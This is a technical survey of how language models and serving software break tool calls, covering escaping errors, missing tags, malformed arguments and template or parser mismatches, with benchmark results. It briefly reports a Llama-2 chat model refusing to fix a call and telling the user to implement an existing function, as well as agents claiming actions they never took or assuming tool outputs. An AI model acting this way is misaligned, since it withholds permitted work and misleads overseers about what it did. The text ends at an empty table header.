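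In August 2024 Aider's developer, Paul Gauthier, tested this on newer models by asking for the same code in Markdown and in JSON. Willison (2024), in *LLMs are bad at returning code in JSON*, gives the pass rates, each an average of five runs. These are three of them:

| Model | Code in Markdown | Code in JSON | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.5% | 54.1% | −6.4 points |
| DeepSeek-Coder V2 0724 | 60.6% | 51.1% | −9.5 points |
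| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 60.0% | 59.6% | −0.4 points |

With Markdown, the three models had almost equal pass rates. With JSON, DeepSeek's model lost about a sixth of its passes and GPT-4o lost hardly any, so the effect of JSON depends heavily on the model. The pass rates measure only whether the code worked, so they don't distinguish a missing backslash from a mistake in the program's logic. Aider's earlier observations suggest that JSON makes both more likely.

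### Correct escapes that JSON mode corrupts

By 2026 many services could force a model to produce valid JSON through constrained decoding, which at each step blocks every token that would break the grammar. This rules out `\_` and `\*`, but it can introduce other escape errors.

Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, found an incorrect escape when its PostgreSQL database rejected some text from an OpenAI model. The text should have contained the French word "Crédit". JSON allows é to be written directly or as the escape `\u00e9`, but the model wrote `\u0000e9`. This is also valid JSON, but it represents a null character, which PostgreSQL doesn't accept in text, followed by the characters `e9`.

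Xiao (2026), in *OpenAI won't let you "escape" freely in JSON mode*, reproduced the error with GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service. Xiao asked the model to write 17 accented or other non-English letters, in upper and lower case, as `\u` escapes. The model made 2,380 attempts at various temperatures, the setting that controls how random the output is. In free text, GPT-4o got all but five right, and those five errors came at very high temperatures. With JSON mode on, all 2,380 were wrong.

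Xiao then added a field for the model to reason in before answering. The reasoning often contained the correct code, but the answer was still corrupt in every case. Xiao found that the ten most likely tokens after `\u00` all continued it as control characters, such as the null character. The service therefore seems to block the rest of the escape for é, so the model has to continue with something else. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this, but its open model gpt-oss-20b made no such errors when Xiao ran a smaller version of the test on Giskard's own server.

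The block doesn't affect a model that writes é directly, but it causes problems when the prompt contains `\u` escapes for the model to imitate. It is easy to include these escapes by accident because Python's `json.dumps` produces them by default.

The same restriction might explain *4.1 mini Model*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum that GPT-4.1-mini replaced a plus sign with `\x002B` in structured JSON output. The correct escape, `\u002B`, begins with the same `\u00` and doesn't represent a control character. The post includes no test that could confirm the connection.

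## Missing keywords, habitual wrappers and refusals

A stray backslash or an extra sentence spoils a call that the parser has found. In other turns, the parser finds no usable call. The model may leave out a required label, use a different wrapper from the one requested, write several commands where the program accepts one, or tell the user to do the work.

### Missing labels and tags

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 models as agents in eight environments, with 1,091 problems in the main test. The prompts asked for a thought and an action in each turn. A run could end in five ways: the model finished the task (correctly or not), exceeded its context limit, ran out of turns or kept repeating itself, chose an action that wasn't allowed, or broke the format.

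| Environment | Ended by invalid format | Ended by invalid action | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 53.3% | 0.0% | 37.9% |
| Card game | 38.5% | 10.2% | 51.2% |
| Web shopping | 17.2% | 0.0% | 54.9% |
| Operating system | 0.0% | 0.9% | 75.0% |
| Web browsing | 0.0% | 8.4% | 56.6% |
| Knowledge graph (a network of linked facts) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 30.1% |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.0% |
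| Household tasks | 0.0% | 64.1% | 13.1% |

The database prompt asked for the line "Action: Operation", followed by a code block containing an SQL statement. In one example, GPT-4 had to change the capacity of a team called Princeton Tigers to 45,000. It explained what SQL's UPDATE statement does, gave the general syntax with placeholders such as `column1 = value1`, listed the values to fill in, and finished with "Let's execute this operation." The reply had no "Action" label, and its only SQL was the template, so a more lenient parser wouldn't have helped.

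Liu and colleagues speculate that models learn output patterns in training and then fail to follow the task's instructions. They think this is more likely when the required format is close to one from the training data but doesn't quite match it. They also give simpler reasons for the high rates of format errors. The database check was strict and allowed no second attempt, and the card game needed long instructions to explain its rules.

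A lack of worked examples may also have contributed to the format failures. *AgentTuning* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reused seven of AgentBench's eight environments. Its prompts for the database and the card game had no worked example, while those for the other five had at least one. If the original AgentBench prompts were the same, the two environments with the most format failures were also the two whose prompts didn't show a correct reply.

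The zeros in the table probably arose because the environments classified errors differently. The same 27 models are unlikely to have kept the format perfectly in five environments and broken it in half of the database runs. Some of the household runs that ended in an "invalid action" probably contained no recognisable action at all.

Overall, invalid format accounted for 10.4% of outcomes for the 19 open models and 6.0% for the eight commercial ones. The gap in invalid actions was wider, at 13.6% against 4.6%. It isn't clear how Liu and colleagues calculated these averages. If each environment in the table above counts equally, the overall format-failure rate is almost 14%, higher than the figure for either group. The comparison therefore supports the claim that open models broke the format more often, but not a precise estimate of how much more often.

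AgentBench doesn't compare base models with their tuned versions, but MINT does. Wang and colleagues counted the turns in which a model produced neither an "execute" nor a "solution" tag. Dividing by the average number of turns gives these shares:

| Model | Base version | Version tuned on instructions or conversation |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLLaMA-7B | 58% | 7% |
| CodeLLaMA-13B | 6% | 2% |
| CodeLLaMA-34B | 3% | 11% |
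| LLaMA-2-7B | 9% | 20% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 7% | 5% |
| Lemur-70B | 5% | 5% |

Chat tuning made missing tags far rarer in CodeLLaMA-7B but more common in CodeLLaMA-34B and LLaMA-2-7B. More than half of LLaMA-2-7B's increase came from the household tasks, where the base model almost never left out a tag and the chat version left one out in about a quarter of its turns. Google's closed model chat-bison-001 also left out the tags in 95% of its turns on programming problems, and it solved none of them.

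### Wrappers learned in training

CodeLLaMA-34B's increase came specifically from the wrong tags it put around its code. CodeLLaMA is a version of Llama 2 that Meta trained further on program code, and CodeLLaMA-Instruct is the version tuned to follow instructions. CodeLLaMA-Instruct-34B wrapped its code in `[PYTHON]` and `[/PYTHON]` at least once in every programming problem, although both the instructions and the worked example in the prompt used the "execute" tag. It did this in none of the reasoning or household tasks.

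The base version never wrote `[PYTHON]`, so the habit came from instruction tuning. Wang and colleagues found a likely source in the CodeLLaMA paper. To create some of the tuning data, CodeLLaMA's developers had asked a model to put code between `[PYTHON]` tags so that a program could extract it easily, but MINT's parser didn't recognise those tags.

The model also had to write Python for the household tasks, but it left out the required tags in only about 1% of its turns. Writing Python was therefore not enough to trigger the wrapper. The model added it when the task was a programming problem, like those in the tuning data.

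In a transcript from Wang and colleagues, the model had to write a function that detects nested brackets. Its first reply used `[PYTHON]`, and MINT returned a message naming the two accepted tags. GPT-4, which was giving the model advice, also pointed out the error. The model then sent the same code in the same wrapper, followed by a copy of MINT's line about the number of steps left. On the third turn, it switched to the "execute" tag, apologized, and sent a "modified solution" that was identical to the first and still wrong.

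Without GPT-4's advice, the model lost about one turn per programming problem to missing tags. This would fit a model that usually starts with `[PYTHON]` and corrects itself after the error message. The effect on its success rate is harder to work out. CodeLLaMA-34B solved 18.4% of the programming problems as a base model and 2.2% after instruction tuning. But CodeLLaMA-Instruct-13B also solved 2.2%, and it wrote `[PYTHON]` in only three of the 136 problems. The 34B model's success rate also fell on household tasks, from 63.4% to 37.3%, although it wrote no `[PYTHON]` tags there.

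A similar error appears in a stronger model from 2024. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a programming agent modelled on SWE-agent. Each reply had to contain some reasoning and a code block labelled `command`. In one example, the model found the method it needed to change, correctly explained that the method should deep-copy a dictionary of error messages, and wrote the new line of code. But it labelled the block `edit 198:198`, the name of the editing tool and the line to replace, so the program couldn't extract a command.

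In ordinary Markdown this label usually names the programming language, and a colleague reading the reply would have known what to do. The model solved only about 11% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. Golubev and colleagues say the main problem was poor instruction following, which led to badly formatted commands. After fine-tuning on its own successful runs, with the malformed turns excluded from the loss, the model solved about 20%. Some of that gain may have come from better problem-solving rather than fewer formatting errors.

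Some recent models choose the right tool but miss the requested format. In *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026), Watt-tool-8B had the best tool-selection score of the open models, an F1 of 88.3% (a measure lowered by both missed and wrongly chosen tools), but its output matched the requested format only 5.53% of the time. The evaluators must have been able to read most of its calls to score its selection so highly. The model may have kept using a format from its training. Most of the other models did not have this problem, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B matched the format more than 99% of the time.

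Models can also learn to call particular tools, whether or not they are defined. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) examined published logs of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, working on software tasks. The model had called `apply_patch` 860 times, although the test set-up didn't define that tool. These calls fail later than calls with a missing wrapper, when the tool name is looked up, but the cause looks similar. OpenAI's coding software has an `apply_patch` tool, and when Mavrin added it to the set-up, the failure disappeared.

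To look for other learned tools, Mavrin gave gpt-oss 651 pieces of reasoning from agent logs without defining any tools. The model still called `container.exec` in 4.8% of cases and `repo_browser.print_tree` in 3.4%. This repetition suggests that it learned the names, since invented ones would probably vary more between attempts. When Mavrin asked the model to list its `repo_browser` tools, it named more than 170, but it called only a handful of them in practice.

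### Several commands in one reply

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also wrote too many commands. In another example from Golubev and colleagues, it had to investigate an error in astropy, a Python library for astronomy. It set out a five-step plan, then wrote three correctly labelled blocks: one to create a file, one to fill it with code to reproduce the error, and one to run it. The program accepted only one command per reply, so it rejected all three.

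Golubev and colleagues' system prompt forbids writing several commands at once, in capital letters, and warns that doing so will cause an error. The commands were in a sensible order, and a program that ran them one after another might well have reproduced the bug. The restriction still has a purpose, because a model that writes three commands at once chooses the second and third without knowing whether the first worked.

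Newer systems still differ in how they handle multiple tool calls. Mavrin's software for gpt-oss treats more than one call in a step as an error and has the model retry up to ten times. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), a benchmark for long-running agents, lets a model call several tools in one turn and runs them in order. If the model sends the user more than one message in that turn, the software keeps only the first.

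### Refusals and calls that never happen

In the AgentTuning study, Llama-2-70b-chat was answering a question from a knowledge graph when one of its function calls returned an error. The model refused to fix the call and told the user to implement the function. The function already existed, and the "user" was a program that could only run calls and return results. Advice to write a missing function might have been useful in an ordinary conversation about code. Zeng and colleagues also fine-tuned the same model on agent tasks, and in their example that version gave the correct call.

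All three sizes of LLaMA-2-chat scored zero on these knowledge-graph tasks. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the models had the necessary ability but lacked training on agent data. Refusals don't fit AgentBench's five outcomes well, since a model that keeps asking the user to do the work could run out of turns. This may be partly why AgentBench's knowledge-graph task had no format failures, while 67.9% of its runs reached the turn limit or ended in repetition.

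A model can also announce a call and then not make it, as GPT-4 did with "Let's execute this operation." *When Agents Look the Same* (2026), which compares how models use tools, has a category called "Omission" for turns in which a model writes something like "Let me call..." and no call follows. Pysklo and colleagues use the label "action hallucination" when an agent claims to have done something that isn't in the record of its actions. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of models diagnosing faults in cloud software, describes a further step in which the model assumes what a tool would have returned and treats it as evidence.

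These failures are easy to miss in systems with a separate field for calls. If that field is empty, the software may treat the text as the final answer and stop without a parsing error. *Ask Now, Use Later* avoids this in its learning sessions by requiring a tool call even for messages to the user. When a model writes plain text without a call, the software intercepts it and prompts the model to resend it through the right tool.

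Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407 never began a tool call on the test questions in *IntentKV* (2026), a paper on reducing the memory that agents need. Instead, they replied fluently with answers made up from memory. Serving software can also cause missing calls. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) traces one complete loss of tool calls to software that blocked the necessary tokens.

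*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* tested models in a ReAct set-up, where they had to use tools to explore a map of the connections between parts of a cloud system. Qwen 3 with 4 billion parameters used the tools in only 23.4% of runs, while the other models averaged about 94.5%. On one of the two datasets, the smaller Qwen model's scores for locating the fault showed little sign of this problem. Its three best guesses included the correct location 43% of the time, close to the 47% of the 32-billion-parameter version. But they included a valid path for how the fault had spread only 2% of the time, compared with 24% when the whole map was in the prompt.

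## Malformed action inputs

A call's arguments can be wrong even when the parser finds the call and the tool's name is right. Some of these errors make the JSON parser fail, while others pass every format check.

### Six faults in one call

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Seal-Tools*, had ChatGPT invent 4,076 tools and write 14,076 requests that need them. One of the tools is close to the Paris example:

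```
getTemperature: Retrieve current temperature information
  location      string, required   (e.g., Beijing, London, New York)
  unit          string, optional   (e.g., Celsius, Fahrenheit)
  time_of_day   string, optional   (e.g., morning, afternoon, night)
```

If the user asks for the temperature in Paris, `{"location": "Paris"}` is a correct action input. It can go wrong in six ways, listed here in the order in which software would notice them:

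| Fault | Example | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Not valid JSON | `{'location': 'Paris'}` | JSON parser |
| Wrong shape | `"Paris"` | Schema check (an object is required) |
| Wrong names | `{"city": "Paris"}` | Schema check (names) |
| Wrong type | `{"location": 75001}` | Schema check (types) |
| Placeholder | `{"location": "your_city"}` | The tool, if it can't find the place |
| Wrong value | `{"location": "London"}` | Nothing |

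Single quotes and trailing commas, like illegal backslashes, stop a strict parser, but a more lenient one can still recover all the information. Truncation is worse because it loses information. If the model reaches its output limit partway through the call, the parser may receive only `{"location": "Par`. Software that adds the missing quotation mark and brace produces valid JSON, but the tool then looks up "Par" instead of the full place name.

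The input `"Paris"` parses because a lone string is valid JSON, but the tool needs an object with named fields. The same fault occurs when a model encodes the object twice, as in `"{\"location\": \"Paris\"}"`. The parser then returns a string, which the program would have to parse again to get the object. Double encoding is easy to miss in a log because the right names and values are visible.

If a function requires `location`, the input `{"city": "Paris"}` omits a required argument and invents another. An invented argument is harder to catch when all the required ones are present, because JSON Schema, a common language for describing arguments, allows extra fields by default. In *Gemini Pro function call tooling errors*, a thread on a Google forum, one developer reported that Gemini had added a parameter called `extension` with the value `default_api`, and another reported calls with no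 arguments.

A common type error is to write a string argument as a number. A program can safely convert the Paris postcode 75001 back to a string, but the postcode of Cambridge, Massachusetts, is 02139, and a JSON number can't begin with zero. A model that writes it as a number must either produce invalid JSON or drop the zero. Another common type error is to write `"unit": null` for an optional argument instead of leaving it out.

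Documentation often uses placeholders such as `your_api_key`, which the reader is supposed to replace. In AgentBench, GPT-4 produced an SQL template with the placeholders in `column1 = value1` still unreplaced. A placeholder is a string, so it passes a string parameter's type check. A schema can exclude placeholders from `unit` by listing the permitted units, but it can't list every city or every valid key.

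If the model passes `"London"` when the user asked about Paris, the tool still runs and returns London's temperature, which the model then reports as the temperature in Paris. Wrong values and most placeholders therefore don't count as format failures.

### Correct format, wrong arguments

Wu and colleagues measured format and arguments separately on their dataset. For each request, a search component selected five tools that seemed relevant, and the model had to write all the necessary calls in one reply. Format accuracy is the share of replies in the required format. Parameter F1 combines precision (the share of the model's arguments that were correct) with recall (the share of the reference answer's arguments that the model supplied).

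| Model | Format accuracy | Tool F1 | Parameter F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-chat-7B | 78.7% | 57.7% | 44.1% |
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 70.8% | 57.3% | 45.4% |
| LLaMA-2-7B (base model) | 40.6% | 34.3% | 25.4% |
| ToolLLaMA-2-7B | 13.4% | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4 | 97.1% | 81.7% | 73.5% |
| LLaMA-2-7B fine-tuned on Seal-Tools | 95.9% | 80.3% | 73.0% |

Vicuna followed the format less often than LLaMA-2-chat, but its arguments were slightly better. GPT-4 almost always got the format right and still scored only 73.5% on parameters.

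Part of this gap comes from choosing the wrong tools, since the model then misses all the arguments of the right ones. To remove this problem, Wu and colleagues ran a second test in which the prompt contained only the tools each request needed. LLaMA-2-chat's parameter F1 on these requests, all of which needed several tools, was 71.4%, compared with 45.0% for multi-tool requests in the first test. The model chose correct tools 99.9% of the time, but about 28% of the arguments it wrote still did not match the reference answers. Some of these may have been acceptable values in different words.

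In the second test, the share of necessary calls each model made was close to its format accuracy: 80.7% and 82.7% for LLaMA-2-chat, 92.8% and 94.1% for ChatGPT, and 98.8% and 98.9% for the fine-tuned model. The missing calls were therefore probably in replies that the evaluation software couldn't read.

LLaMA-2-chat followed the format almost twice as often as its base model, which suggests that chat training does not always make a model worse at following the format. ToolLLaMA, which has the same base model but learned tool use from a different dataset, did far worse than either. Wu and colleagues attribute this to training on a single dataset, which they say damaged the model's understanding of other instructions.

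Their own fine-tuned model made different mistakes. Most of its parameter errors came from extracting the wrong words from the request. In another 7%, it left out a required argument, in 9% it added an argument the user hadn't mentioned, and in 14% it misunderstood the request or didn't convert the value into the required form.

### Missing arguments in newer models

In tests of newer models, many of the errors appear only after the JSON has parsed. These tests differ too much from those of 2023 to measure the change since then, but they show which faults remain.

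*SMH-Bench* (2026) has 1,100 requests for simulated smart homes with up to 135 devices. In the one-shot version, the model receives a full description of the home and writes a single JSON object, with no chance to correct it. In the interactive version, it calls tools step by step and sees the results, including error messages. The paper sorts the errors of four models into categories, and these are the ones that concern the format or the arguments:

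| Error | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot: unreadable JSON or failed request | 1 (0.7%) | 58 (22.7%) | 2 (0.9%) | 24 (6.0%) |
| One-shot: missing required argument | 2 (1.5%) | 2 (0.8%) | 2 (0.9%) | – |
| One-shot: invalid `None` value | – | 33 (12.9%) | – | – |
| One-shot: wrong argument name | – | – | – | 73 (18.2%) |
| Interactive: missing required argument | 33 (23.4%) | 56 (39.7%) | 9 (4.5%) | 16 (6.1%) |
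| Interactive: invalid `None` value | 32 (22.7%) | 8 (5.7%) | – | 6 (2.3%) |
| Interactive: integer instead of string | – | – | – | 11 (4.2%) |

The percentages are shares of each model's categorised errors in that version of the test, not of its requests. Claude's 22.7% represents 58 cases of bad JSON, which could affect at most about 5% of the 1,100 requests.

That category also combines replies that didn't parse with requests to the model that failed, and the paper gives no separate figures. Most of Claude's 58 errors may have been parsing errors, because the interactive version sends the model more requests per task yet has no errors of this kind. But the software may have recorded failed requests differently in the two versions.

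In the interactive version, missing arguments and invalid `None` values (Python's equivalent of `null`) made up nearly half of the categorised errors for both Gemini and Claude. Both models completed about 85% of the tasks, so the total number of errors was fairly small. GPT-5.4 rarely left out an argument, and DeepSeek's most common error besides missing results was making too many tool calls.

In one example, the user asked the model to start a bathroom water heater. The model found the right device and looked up the schema for `start_heating`, which required a mode, a quantity of water and a target temperature. It sent only the mode, `quick`, and the simulator rejected the call. As the paper describes it, the request didn't include a quantity or a temperature, so the model had to choose sensible values or ask for them.

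*DrSai* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more persistent version of this fault in a multi-agent system for particle physics. Eight models each ran ten measurement tasks ten times. The system divided each task into twelve sub-tasks and allowed up to nine retries per sub-task. GPT-4o usually chose the right tool, but its arguments kept breaking the schema, for example by leaving out required keys. These errors often remained after nine retries.

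He et al. report that the newer models DeepSeek-v4-flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.6-plus could also fail on short structured outputs, possibly because they reasoned for too long about simple tasks. Still, GLM-5.2 had the highest overall success rate of the eight models.

A missing argument doesn't always matter. In *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling*, Rezagholizadeh and Samiee (2026) fine-tuned a Google model with only 270 million parameters to control a phone. On 965 test examples, the model always named the right functions, but its arguments exactly matched the reference answer in only 76.5%.

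The model scored zero on the 71 examples that began with a phone call or an email because it left out a true-or-false argument. The missing argument for emails was `create_chooser`, which the schema lists as optional. For phone calls it was `dial_call`, which determines whether the phone dials directly or opens the dial pad. When Rezagholizadeh and Samiee rescored the same replies, treating both missing values as false and ignoring differences in other optional arguments, the model's score rose to 100%.

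This second score may be too generous. The reference answer for `dial_call` was sometimes true, so a default of false would sometimes be wrong. The score also conflicts with the paper's explanation that some text-message failures came from changes to the phone number. The recipient's number is a required argument, so a wrong number should have failed the second test too. Missing true-or-false values may explain more of the failures than the paper suggests, because about a third of the prompts needed several calls and the paper groups the results by the first call only.

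### Values the model hasn't obtained

Suppose the user asks for the temperature at the location of their next meeting. The model needs to check the calendar before it calls `getTemperature`. If it writes `{"location": "London"}` before the calendar has returned anything, the call is valid, but the model has guessed the city.

Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, tested seven models on artificial function-calling tasks. Each task gave the model some starting values and a set of functions with random names such as `func_yep`. The model had to find a target value by working out which functions to call and passing the result of one to the next. All the values were three-digit numbers. A function that received a wrong input returned a random wrong number instead of an error message, so the model got no direct warning of its mistake.

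Maekawa and colleagues checked each faulty call for four problems in a fixed order and recorded the first one they found:

| Problem | Share of each model's faulty calls |
|---|---|
| The function doesn't exist | 0–2.4% |
| Wrong number of inputs | 0–0.9% |
| The model hasn't obtained the value yet | 66.8–81.3% |
| The model has obtained the value but uses a wrong one | 17.9–33.2% |

The number of faulty calls ranged from 235 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which often stopped after about one call, to 13,180 for GPT-5-mini. The table has no category for calls that didn't parse, so it can't show how often that happened. When calls did parse, these models almost always used a real function and the right number of inputs.

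Maekawa and colleagues then changed each function to return its result along with all the values found so far. This gave the model no new information, but GPT-5's success rate on tasks that required five functions rose from 62.5% to 81.3%, so many of its errors had come from losing track of values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 gained little or did slightly worse.

A valid string can also contain obvious nonsense. In *Function calls consistently produce garbage in parameters*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer showed a call to `read_file` whose `path` argument began with a plausible filename but continued with stray brackets, the words "JSON decode error" and several sentences about how to fix the path. The call was still valid JSON, and the path was a string, as required. The developer saw corrupted calls like this at least 30% of the time and suspected a fault on OpenAI's side.

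### Malformed calls in vendors' documentation

A comment in the code of OpenAI's JavaScript library warns developers that the model doesn't always produce valid JSON and may invent parameters. *Don't trust the output for functions*, a thread on the company's forum, quotes the comment. OpenAI advises developers to validate the arguments before calling the function.

The first of these problems should now be rarer. According to an OpenAI help page, the company's service automatically applies JSON constraints to function-call arguments on compatible models, but other models may lack this protection. Valid JSON can still have missing fields or wrong values, as in the smart-home errors.

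Google's service reports why the model stopped writing, and one possible reason is `MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL`. Google Cloud's *Class FinishReason (1.153.1)* defines this only as an invalid function call, which could cover several of the faults in the first table. Truncation has its own code, `MAX_TOKENS`. Google's Firebase documentation lists further codes for a tool call made when no tools were available, too many calls in a row, and a malformed response.

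The MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL finish reason can leave developers without the faulty call they need to diagnose the error. In *MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL finish reason happens too frequently with vertex AI*, one developer asked Google to return the call so that an application could tell the model what was wrong. Another wrote that the same request worked about 70% of the time.

Developers have linked the `MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL` error to long inputs and long arguments. In *Getting FinishReason.MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL when function calling arugments contain large amount of text content*, one developer reported it with Gemini 2.0 Flash when using a tool meant to save a long text to a file.

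A similar 2026 report, *MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL on function-response continuation with large context (gemini-3.1-pro-preview, reproducible)*, describes an error in a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first call worked, but the error appeared after the developer returned the tool's result. The conversation contained roughly 8,000 to 16,000 tokens of repetitive text. The developer reproduced the error on 91 of 99 affected items, which is not a measure of how often Gemini fails in general. The response contained neither text nor a call, so it is impossible to tell which argument was wrong, or whether the model wrote one.

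A `MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL` error doesn't prove that the model was at fault. Users of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, got this error with Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. A reply in *Cursor throws 'MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL' when using Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 3 Flash* attributes it to the way Cursor formats function calls for Google's service.

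## Faults in templates and parsers that look like model faults

As the Cursor errors suggest, software can break a function call either when the server builds the prompt or when a parser reads the model's reply. In both cases, the developer sees a capable model that seems unable to call tools.

### From the prompt to the parsed call

The server hosting the model builds the prompt with the chat template, and the model writes its call in the syntax it learned in training. A parser made for that syntax then copies the call into the `tool_calls` field, the only place most agent software checks for calls.

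If the server has no suitable parser, the call stays in `content` as ordinary text. A chat window prints it, and a voice agent reads it aloud. Wilson (2026), in *Your model isn’t bad at tool calling. Your serving stack is*, gives the example of an agent that says "call colon finish underscore conversation farewell message". LiveKit, which published the post, sells hosting that includes the parsers, so the example illustrates the fault but isn't evidence of how common it is.

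A parser made for a different version of the model can also be useless. *IntentKV* tried to run GLM-4-9B-Chat on the model-serving program SGLang. The model wrote structured calls in its own format, but SGLang's `glm45` parser was made for the later GLM-4.5 release, which has a different tokenizer and chat template. The parser returned garbage, and the results table lists zero tool calls for the model. The researchers estimated that adapting the parser would take 100 to 150 lines of code, plus changes to the template, and left this for later.

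Models that reason before answering need another parser to separate the reasoning from the reply. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* (2026) reports tests of models on Dynamo, the company's serving software. Kimi K2.6 failed 22 of 36 requests, and NVIDIA attributed 21 of those failures to Dynamo. Three of the 21 were timeouts, and in the other 18 Dynamo mishandled the reply, for example by leaving a call in the reasoning text. After fixes to Dynamo, the model failed only two requests, neither because of Dynamo. But gpt-oss-120b failed 14 of 48 requests both before and after the update, and NVIDIA attributed 12 of the failures mainly to the model, which often made one call when the prompt asked for several.

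A parser can also damage a call after finding it. In NVIDIA's tests, when Gemma 4 had to pass an SQL string containing text that resembled a marker, the string in the resulting call stopped just before that text. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes open-source parsers that could produce invalid calls when the server streamed a reply in pieces of more than one token.

### Small differences in the prompt

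*Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon* (Halloran, 2026) examines a small model whose template includes a default instruction about using tools. The template drops this default if the developer supplies any system message (general instructions at the start of a conversation), even one of two characters. Replies that needed several calls then broke into malformed text.

Halloran tried supplying the default instruction as the system message, word for word, but the calls still broke. The template adds two line breaks after a developer's message and none after its own default, and the model's tool training had probably included only the version without line breaks. Halloran solved this by letting the template insert its default and then adding the developer's instructions after it. The paper doesn't give failure rates for the two versions, so the size of the effect is unknown.

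A template can also cause a model to make unnecessary function calls. Schwartz, in *LangChain and Ollama Make Building Local Tool Calling Agents Easy*, found that Meta had published conflicting templates for Llama 3.1, and that Ollama had based its Llama 3.2 template on the one from Meta's website. This template contained an instruction to respond to every user message with a function call, even "Hello!".

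Schwartz ran four small tests 100 times each, for a maximum score of 4. Llama 3.2 scored 1.61 with Ollama's template, 2.15 with one from Meta's code repository, and 3.66 with a reworded version of Meta's template. With all three, it used the tool correctly in at least 97% of runs. The main improvement was in how often it avoided calling the tool when the user said hello or asked for a simple subtraction, which rose from 0% to 99% of runs. Schwartz had chosen the new wording after trying the same greeting and subtraction, so the highest score is probably too high.

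### When the template and parser don't match

In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, Wang and Sang (2026) changed the template and the parser separately while keeping the model's weights the same. They ran Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct in vLLM, another serving program, on 200 cases from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used benchmark.

vLLM's documentation recommends a parser called Hermes for the Qwen2.5 family. Hermes looks for calls between a particular pair of tags, but the Coder model puts its JSON in a Markdown code block. Wang and Sang compared this set-up with a template and parser that other developers had made for the Coder model. The new template shows the model examples with a different pair of tags, which the new parser recognises. These are the numbers of cases in which the parser found a call in the first reply:

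| Parser | Standard template | Coder template |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 0 | 0 |
| Coder parser | 0 | 196 |

A developer who changed only one component would have seen no improvement and might have blamed the model. With both changes, the official score on simple Python calls rose from 0.00 to 0.96. The score on multi-turn tasks rose only from 0.00 to 0.19, so most still failed for other reasons.

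Wang and Sang checked 4,254 stored replies and found no bug in vLLM's Hermes parser, which had accepted every reply it should have under its own rules. The documentation's advice covered the whole model family, but nobody had confirmed that it worked for the Coder version.

A mismatch like this can also hide differences between models. On 100 programming problems, the Hermes parser found no calls from any of the five sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, so all five would look equally incapable if judged by `tool_calls` alone. But the number of replies containing a recognisable call rose from 0 for the smallest model to 80 for the largest.

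The general-purpose Qwen2.5-Instruct models did better with the Hermes parser, which found calls in 88 of 100 replies from the largest model. Some of their failures were real format failures, usually because the model put Python code in a JSON string without escaping quotation marks or line breaks. One server can therefore have both parser faults and model faults.

### Kimi K2 on vLLM

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces a case with several causes. Kimi K2 is an open model from Moonshot AI, which also sells access to it. On Moonshot's set of 4,000 test requests, the company's own service produced 1,286 valid calls and no schema errors. The same model on vLLM produced 218 valid calls.

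Only 30 of the calls on vLLM failed the schema check, while about a thousand were missing because the model wrote plain text instead. The investigation found three faults.

1. Missing start of the reply. A setting called `add_generation_prompt` makes the template end with the markers that open the assistant's turn. Without them, the prompt stopped after the user's message and the model simply continued the text. For security, vLLM passes a template only the settings that its function names explicitly. Kimi's function accepted this one through a catch-all argument, so vLLM dropped it without an error.
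2. Empty content. When a model calls a tool without any comment, the text of that message is empty. vLLM converted the empty string into a list containing one empty text item. Kimi's template was written for strings, so it printed the whole list into the prompt, brackets included, just before the earlier call.
3. A strict parser. Kimi's calls have identifiers such as `functions.search:2`, and vLLM's parser found the tool's name by splitting this at the full stop. The model sometimes wrote `search:2`, which made the parser raise an error and discard a call that was otherwise valid.

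In the third fault, the model did make a mistake, but the prompt encouraged it. Some conversation histories contained short identifiers from other systems, and the model imitated them. Moonshot's service rewrites old identifiers before they reach the model. Correcting the first two faults also made the bad identifiers less common.

| | vLLM before | vLLM after | Moonshot's service |
|---|---|---|---|
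| Calls attempted | 248 | 1,325 | 1,286 |
| Schema errors | 30 | 318 | 0 |
| Valid calls | 218 | 1,007 | 1,286 |

(The post's text gives 971 valid calls after the fixes, but its table gives 1,007, which matches Moonshot's published figure.)

Valid calls rose more than fourfold, but the share of attempted calls that passed the schema check fell from 88% to 76%. In some of the new errors, the model called a tool that appeared earlier in the conversation but wasn't available for the current request. This is a model fault, and Moonshot's service prevents it by blocking the tokens for unavailable tools. The service's perfect score therefore reflects both the model and this safeguard.

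### The same model on different hosts

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* uses the same 4,000 requests to compare companies that host Kimi K2. Trigger similarity is an F1 score for whether a host makes calls on the same requests as Moonshot's service. Schema accuracy is the share of those calls that match the schema. These are some of the results for Kimi K2 0905 from November 15, 2025:

| Host or software | Trigger similarity | Calls attempted | Schema accuracy |
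|---|---|---|---|
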